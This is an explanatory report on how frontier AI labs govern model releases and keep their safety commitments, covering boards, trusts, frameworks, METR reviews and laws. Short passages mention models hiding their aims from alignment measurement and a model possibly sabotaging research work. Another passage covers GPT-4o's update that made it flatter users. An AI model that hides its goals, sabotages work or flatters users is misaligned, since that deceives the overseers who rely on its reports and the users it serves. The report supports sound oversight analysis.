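At the leading AI companies, senior executives usually make the final decision to release a model. Staff advise them, and a board of directors supervises them. Anthropic and OpenAI also each have a body meant to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI's business. The trust and the foundation have more control over who runs the company than over any particular release, although a committee of the foundation can stop one.

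### From the product team to the board

Product staff know how much demand there is for a new model and what a delay would cost. Safety staff know how the model did in tests and how well its safeguards work. Both groups pass their evidence to more senior people, and each company has its own rules about who decides.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also let executives decide without the group, so its members couldn't block a release by withholding advice. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can step in after that, but the framework doesn't require the committee's approval, so a launch goes ahead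 unless the committee objects.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also leaves the decision to executives. The 2025 version gave it to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but didn't need either's consent. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) says the policy still relied on executive approvals in June 2026, with external review in some cases. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on such decisions.

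Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation above it. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, councils inside Google approve a response plan when a model reaches an early warning level for a dangerous ability. The framework names three possible councils but doesn't specify which must approve. The managers and directors of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, rank above the councils. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

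The main bodies have these powers:

| Body | Information | Power over a release | Who appoints it | Who can override it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer | Test results, safeguard reports and expert comments | Approve or refuse | The board appoints the chief executive | The board |
| Anthropic's board | What executives report | Can direct or replace the chief executive | The trust fills four seats, and shareholders fill three | The trust and shareholders can replace directors |
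| Anthropic's trust | Executives' decisions, and advance notice of some major transactions | None directly; it elects and removes four directors | Existing trustees | A large enough shareholder vote can change the trust |
| OpenAI's advisory group | Risk assessments and safeguard reports | Advise | Executives | The chief executive |
| OpenAI's chief executive | The group's recommendation | Approve or refuse | The business's board | The safety committee and the board |
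| OpenAI's safety committee | Reports it can demand from executives | Veto | The foundation's board | Probably the foundation's board |
| Google's councils | Test results and response plans | Approve | Google's management | Probably more senior managers |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study scored documents rather than behavior, so a company may do better in practice than its framework suggests. But unclear rules probably favor the people already preparing a launch, because an employee who wants to stop it has to know whom to persuade.

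### The legal duty of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's business. Section 365 of the state's corporation law requires the board to manage such a company "in a manner that balances" shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

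The law doesn't rank or weight these interests. A director's decision meets the duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a three-month delay would lose a company $5 billion in sales, and its safety staff disagree about how dangerous the model is. If the board studied the evidence, it would almost certainly be within the law whether it waited or released the model. The law therefore protects directors who choose caution but rarely requires them to.

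Directors of ordinary corporations have wide discretion, because courts seldom second-guess business decisions. They would normally justify a delay as good for shareholders in the long run, for example because it avoids lawsuits. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also delay a model to protect people outside the company, even if shareholders will never recover the lost sales.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly lowered the threshold. In May 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so about 24,100 shares would now be enough at that price.

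These shareholders could argue that the board had neglected the public, but they have more reason to complain that it gave up profits. Someone harmed by a model can't use this provision, because the law says that directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. That person could still bring another kind of claim, such as negligence. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report.

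The requirement that directors be disinterested is weaker than it sounds, because owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. If a delay lowered the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still lose about $400 million on the 20% they keep.

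### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as its answer to such pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" members with a growing power to choose directors. They now elect four of the seven directors, using a special share that gives them no other general vote and no claim on profits. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

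The trustees can influence the company's decisions but do not make them. Cory Weinberg, a business reporter, writes that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings, where they advise on policy and safety. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions, but the power described in the share-sale filing is narrower. To stop a release against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to overrule him, or replace those directors with people who would.

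The trust has a majority on the board only when all four of its seats are filled. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one was empty in early October, after a resignation in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive could normally break a tie, so Amodei could have won a vote on a release even if all three of the trust's directors had opposed him. These rules applied before the public sale, when Anthropic was expected to amend its charter again, but any vacancy among the trust's seats would still help the chief executive if the new charter had a similar tie-break.

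The founders' power comes from another special share, held by a company the seven of them own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

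Shareholders don't normally vote on product releases, so the founders' share doesn't directly decide one. But it prevents investors who are angry about a delay from electing new directors, even if they all vote together. It would protect the founders equally if they released a model too soon, and the only internal check would then be the trust and its directors.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if they have the employees' support. Employees get their own class of share, which votes only on limited matters. Shareholders have also had a way to override the trust since it began. Lawyers who helped design it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. AI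 Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

The new share structure partly answers that objection, because outside investors can't outvote the founders. Founders and employees are more likely than an outside fund to care about the mission, but most of them have a lot of money in the company. The trust can probably survive an ordinary disagreement with management, but it would be much weaker against founders and staff who agreed that a model should be released.

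Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. According to the filing, trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist who advises the government on security. They are well qualified to ask whether managers are following a sound process, but they would need independent technical advice to assess the quality of a safety test.

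### What the filing tells investors about caution

Before Anthropic filed, Morningstar advised investors to look for signs that safeguards could slow releases or limit sales of the most capable models. The filing discusses at least one such safeguard, the data-retention rule for Fable that some banks and healthcare providers couldn't accept. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, apart from bringing outside evaluators into the company.

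The filing is more direct about the dangers of the technology, warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that Anthropic's models do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic's ability to measure its models' alignment may decline as they get better at hiding their aims. That is a problem for every body in the table above, because they all rely on such measurements.

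Warnings like these, that the technology could be catastrophic, make it harder for investors who read them before buying shares to claim later that a safety delay was a surprise. A more specific warning would protect the company more, for example that it might withhold its best model for months while a competitor sold a similar one.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, required that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation keep control. Under the terms they agreed with OpenAI, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, although it owns only 26% of the company. The Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures, and it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety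 thresholds.

Another term legally requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, and a director would find it hard to defend a dangerous release by pointing to lost sales. But someone first has to recognize that a decision is about safety. For example, staff could tell the board that a classifier that blocks fewer requests is an improvement for customers, and mention the added risk only in an appendix.

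The committee's power suits a dispute over a single model better than that of Anthropic's trust, because the committee can stop a release without removing anyone from their job. It also has more technical expertise available. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Kolter doesn't sit on the business's board, and Christiano attends its meetings only as a nonvoting observer.

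Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards, so they supervise a business they also help to run. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the 2025 terms stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. The foundation also has its own financial interest, because its stake in the business pays for its charitable work. A long delay that reduced the value of the business would leave less money for charity.

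### Who has actually held models back

Executives made the best-documented decisions to hold a model back. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research and didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. The trust didn't yet have any seats on Anthropic's board, so it wasn't responsible for that delay. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision about GPT-6 Astra in 2026, after advice from the internal group.

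Internal reviewers have a mixed record. The New York Times reported in 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the company from launching its chatbot, Bard. According to the newspaper's sources, their director removed the recommendation against launching from their report and played down the risks. She replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks, and that Google had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If she was right, the reviewers influenced how Google released Bard, even though they couldn't stop the release.

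OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft could run the test without the board's knowledge, so the approval rule worked only if someone asked the board first.

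OpenAI's directors used a much stronger power on November 17, 2023, when they dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the board, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so this didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. It did show that directors can be unable to enforce a decision they have the legal authority to make.

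OpenAI's current safety committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model in 2024, but OpenAI didn't report that the review changed anything. The public record contains no clear case of that committee, Anthropic's board or Anthropic's trust blocking a release.

The lack of public vetoes is only weak evidence that boards and committees are passive. Executives who expect a veto may fix a problem before the committee sees it, and a board can persuade executives privately. But a committee that never objected to anything would leave the same public record. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know what these bodies asked for and whether executives changed their plans in response.

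### Whether the power to remove directors is too blunt

The main argument for structures like Anthropic's is that they influence decisions long before anyone votes. If people with no shares choose most of the directors, the board is more likely to hire a cautious chief executive and to accept lower profits in a bad quarter. Investors can't undo this by buying more shares. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss also has a reason to listen to it.

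Critics can reply that the power of Anthropic's trustees to replace directors is too drastic for most disagreements, which are about things like a few weeks of testing or a slightly stricter classifier. Replacing directors to get three more weeks of testing, for example, would cause turmoil among staff and customers, and might do more damage than the release. Reasonable trustees would therefore let the release go ahead. Because a chief executive can predict this, the threat is believable only when the danger is extreme.

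The trustees would also have trouble keeping up with releases. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and changed its safeguards and usage limits between releases. The company's coding tool changes several times a week. Part-time trustees can't review all of this, and approving each new system prompt would be a poor use of their time and expertise.

The power to remove directors suits long-term problems, such as a chief executive who repeatedly ignores warnings or a board that stops asking about safety. It is of little use for decisions about individual releases, where someone needs to be able to delay a release without starting a fight for control of the company. OpenAI's committee has that power on paper. Anthropic could give a similar power to a board committee of trust-elected directors without changing its share structure.

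Such a committee needs time as well as authority. The company could send it the final test results ten working days before a major release and let any member hold the launch for one week. A longer delay would need a majority vote. A single worried member could then get more time to examine the evidence but couldn't block a model indefinitely.

The one-week limit matters because the more people hold a veto, the more likely it is that someone will object to a sound release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. If ten people had such a veto over a model, and each had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a sound release, they would hold up about 40% of sound releases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company could tolerate that if each false alarm took a few days to resolve, but not if each took two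 months.

### Keeping a register of release decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies write a record of each important decision before they act on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether the company could still reverse it, and what happened afterward. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary naming the decision-maker.

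OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, is a good example of what a register might have changed. An entry for it could have looked like this:

| Part of the record | What it would have contained |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence | Good results on standard tests and in a trial with users; no test for flattery |
| Challenge | Some expert testers thought that the model's behavior was slightly off |
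| Decision | Release, with the name of the executive responsible and a written answer to the testers |
| Reversibility | The old version was available, and restoring it would take about a day |
| Outcome | OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after completing the rollout |

The written answer is the most useful part. It would have taken the executive perhaps an hour to write, and would have required explaining why users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. While writing it, the executive might have noticed that nobody had tested for flattery.

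Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that staff may record an objection only after the decision, when it can no longer change anything, and that a name on a record is "decoration" if it can have no consequences. They also want the register to include earlier choices that make a release hard to stop, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. They suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is more informative than the number of releases stopped because a committee could be doing its job very well by improving releases without blocking any.

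Lawyers would probably object that these records could become evidence in a lawsuit, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Staff who worry about this may write less or discuss the important points by phone. The proposal would partly address this by withholding the detailed evidence and the names of objectors from the public. It would also have reviewers judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, not whether it turned out well. Otherwise, executives might refuse every difficult release to protect themselves.

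No outside supervisor with this role exists yet, but Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee could read the full records now. A year of records would give the trustees much better evidence than a board presentation when they decide whether to keep a director. The records might show, for example, that executives had overridden the same safety team six times, and the trustees could judge whether the reasons were good.

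The register should cover new models, wider access to restricted ones and any loosening of safeguards against severe harm. Routine updates need only a short entry by the person who approved them. Internal auditors could compare the register with the company's server logs a few times a year to find models that reached users without an entry. This check could have caught the Bing test in India within months, but it was a newspaper that reported the test more than a year later.

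## Making public commitments and being held to them

Outsiders who can't see how a developer makes its decisions can still compare its conduct with the promises it makes in safety frameworks, product announcements and apologies. Some of these promises are easy to check, while others are worded so loosely that nobody could show the developer had broken them.

### Four kinds of promise

Developers promise to have safeguards in place before they release models with dangerous abilities, to keep quality steady, to give notice of changes and to widen access later. Anthropic has made all four kinds of promise. The first and third sentences below come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The second comes from its April postmortem on Claude Code, and the fourth is its June condition for releasing a model like Mythos to the public.

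| Promise | Anthropic's words | What would be a breach | Who could detect it | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Letting classifiers or security become weaker than before | Mostly staff, though outside testers might find a weak classifier | The board, or California if the same promise is in Anthropic's legal compliance documents |
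| Steady quality | "We never intentionally degrade our models" | Making a model worse on purpose | Staff, or investigators who can read internal messages | A consumer protection agency or a court, if the statement misled customers |
| Notice | "we will publicly share the updated version prior to or on its effective date" | Applying a new policy before publishing it | Staff, and outsiders if the dates don't match | Mainly the board |
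| Wider access | Safeguards must be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" | Releasing the model with weaker safeguards, or holding it back once they are strong enough | Staff, and testers who get past the safeguards | Mainly the board |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against the theft of its models and their use to make chemical or biological weapons.

The promise of notice is the easiest to check, but it allows Anthropic to publish a major change on the day it takes effect. The promise of wider access has no date or test, so customers who think they have waited too long can't prove it. Moonshot kept its promise to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, which was much easier to check because anyone could see on that day whether the files were there.

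A company can miss its own lapses. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Anthropic then raised its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. An outsider would have had little chance of finding the gap first.

Anthropic has also reported four smaller lapses of its own from the first year of its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026). They include finishing a round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

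### A promise about intent and a promise about results

Anthropic wrote "We never intentionally degrade our models" in the same post that explained how Claude Code had become worse. The claim covers only intentional degradation, so the memory bug and the word limit's unintended effect on code did not contradict it.

The lower default reasoning effort is harder to classify, because Anthropic chose it knowing that the answers would be slightly worse. The sentence is still true if "models" means the trained weights, but not if it means what customers get under the model's name. Anthropic did tell users about the change and let them switch back.

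Anthropic could make a promise about results, for example that Claude Code's success rate on a fixed set of coding tasks at default settings won't fall by more than 2 percentage points without a week's notice. Any of the three changes could have broken that promise if the drop was large enough, whatever Anthropic had intended. Customers could check it without access to the company's messages. If 12% of results change between identical runs, as in the Qwen Code experiment, they would need about 1,900 tasks to reliably detect a 2-point drop.

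Promises about results are also harder to keep, because even a careful company will have bugs. A developer could reasonably refuse to guarantee steady quality but promise to fix a confirmed decline within a week or give customers credit. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits after the Claude Code problems, but it hadn't promised this beforehand.

The sentence is also in the present tense, so it doesn't clearly cover what Anthropic will do if it runs short of computing capacity next year. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic made more specific promises, such as to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. An auditor could check that promise against the company's test records.

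### How an if-then framework works

A safety framework is mostly a set of conditional promises. Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal version in which the developer measures both the danger and the safeguards. When the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. If the developer can't achieve that, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

Here is an invented example:

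1. **The test.** The developer measures how many people with basic biology training can complete a weapons-related planning exercise, with and without the model.
2. **The "if".** The promise applies if the model raises the success rate from 20% to 40% or more.
3. **The "then".** Twenty expert testers must spend 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.
4. **The fallback.** If they find one, the developer delays the release, fixes the problem and repeats the test.

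The developer should set the level in step 2 below the point of real danger, because tests can miss some of a model's ability. It also has to settle all four parts in advance. Otherwise it could choose an easier test after seeing the results, or decide that whatever safeguards it already has are appropriate.

Real frameworks are much less exact than this. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often. For future models, it has also replaced most lists of required controls with the need for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This lets Anthropic use new evidence, but an outsider who finds the argument weak can't easily show that the company broke its word.

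The three best-known frameworks differ in how much they require before a release:

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition for release | Executives decide whether the benefits justify the risks, and explain their reasons in regular Risk Reports | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm; a Critical one also needs safeguards during development | Once a model reaches a critical capability level, a company body has to approve a safety case |
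| Main exception | Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting its own recommendations for the industry if others don't | OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a competitor's release | Google may take into account whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| Amendment | The board approves changes after consulting the trust | Executives decide after advice from the safety group, with a review at least once a year | The company reviews the framework at least once a year |

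Of the three commitments, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are closer to the invented example because they make a release conditional on adequate safeguards. But each company decides what counts as adequate. OpenAI's commitment had some effect in August 2026, when the company delayed GPT-6 Astra and paused some training.

Anthropic's firmest promises are now about disclosure. It has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, say where it has redacted the public version, and publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

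### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its first policy, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

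Anthropic had already narrowed some details of its commitments by then. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, it decided that its ASL-3 security didn't have to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who steals a model. That change took effect eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger.

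On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a policy that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. It reasons that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

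In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. This added little, because any company is free to do that. The current version goes slightly further, saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but both depend on what its competitors have done.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The rewrite introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals that the company grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and trust must both approve the report. Readers can therefore learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than they could in 2023, but the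 company no longer makes a general promise to stop.

### Whether developers should be able to revise their promises

Anthropic would have spent time on the wrong problems if it had kept every detail of its 2023 policy. The original version treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but Anthropic later decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify them. Testing every three months had also forced staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones.

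Those revisions followed from new information about models and tests. The change to the pause promise is different, because the company already had strong competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen that a pause would help them. The main purpose of such a promise is to make the company pause even when pausing hurts its business. If the company can withdraw the promise once that harm becomes clear, customers and regulators shouldn't rely on it.

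The timing also raises doubts. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It replaced the policy two weeks later. On July 8, it narrowed the definition of a similar threshold so that it wouldn't apply if AI tools were speeding up research but the overall rate of progress stayed the same. A week later, according to outside reviewers, its models may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

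This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rules to avoid them. In February, it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, even though it had concluded the model was below the threshold. Its explanation for the July change also makes sense, since the threshold was meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. In November, Anthropic wrote in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. By then, however, crossing the threshold meant more security research, monitoring and outside review, with no general duty to pause.

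A developer could keep the benefits of revising its commitments by treating stricter and weaker changes differently. Stricter rules could apply immediately, while weaker ones could apply after 90 days, and only to models that the company hadn't started training when it announced the change. Under this policy, Anthropic could still have changed its testing interval, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the older security standard. The company might sometimes have to delay a model because of a rule it no longer believes in, but that is worth accepting so that other people can rely on its promises.

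### How outsiders scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tested how much the frameworks commit companies to do. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, and Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, had the lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion:

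| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The combined scores show that most companies could promise much more by adopting existing practices, but that even the best of these practices fall well short in risk analysis, where the science is less developed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition, and noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause.

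Scoring requires some judgment, and the scores measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. Low scores are understandable in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it replaced two months later. The researchers would probably have marked the new version down for dropping the promise to pause but given it credit for the Risk Reports.

They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company keeps a log of changes. Anthropic's detailed log made it possible to trace the history above.

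### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has examined Anthropic's reports more closely than outsiders usually can. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models automating research. In an updated review, METR anticipated changes to the public report, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

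Anthropic published its second risk report in August. In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

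The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied on the report alone.

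METR had much more access for its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes access to interviews, internal training data and test results for unreleased models between August 12 and October 29. METR didn't ask to use the models itself. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

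The main benchmark analysis gave a speedup of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its illustration, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold improvement (9²). A year at 1.97 times the normal rate would bring about a 76-fold improvement (9^1.97), which is hard to distinguish from 81-fold in practice.

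Brinsa reports that METR derived the 1.97 figure from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that a true figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

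### What readers couldn't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its highest-level conclusions and lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can examine the benchmark trend and its uncertainty, but they can't check all the evidence METR used to decide how much of the speedup came from AI or to reach its overall estimate. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

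Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it speeds up its research would be valuable to a competitor. But it doesn't explain why the public report sounded more certain than the private one, because Anthropic could have published its doubt about the factor of 2 without revealing a training method.

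Some critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. He wrote this after Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

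METR's harsh verdict on the misalignment section is evidence that these ties haven't kept it from criticizing Anthropic. But Gyges is right that METR lacks power, because it needs Anthropic's permission to get access, whereas a bank supervisor can rely on the law if a bank refuses to cooperate.

Anthropic has stricter rules for what it calls a full external review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or live with, be related to or be in a relationship with anyone there. The trust has to approve them, and they can publish what they like apart from confidential information. October's review didn't meet the publishing condition, because Anthropic could have vetoed it. The review didn't have to meet it, since a full review is mandatory only when a report covers models above the research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic has now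 acknowledged crossing that threshold, so its next report will be a good test of the rule.

### How promises acquire legal force

Laws can require a developer to make certain promises and keep them, or punish it for misleading people about what it does. These are the main ones that apply to Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Law | What it does | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
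| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties and requires reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
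| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Bans unfair and deceptive business practices | Usually an order first, with fines for breaking it | The commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI |

SB 53 lets the state's attorney general enforce a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In an early dispute, reported by Fortune in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, so a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

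Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the state may be unable to fine the company just for departing from that policy. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a misleading Risk Report could still cause the company legal trouble.

The EU's powers are broader because they don't depend only on what a company has promised. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

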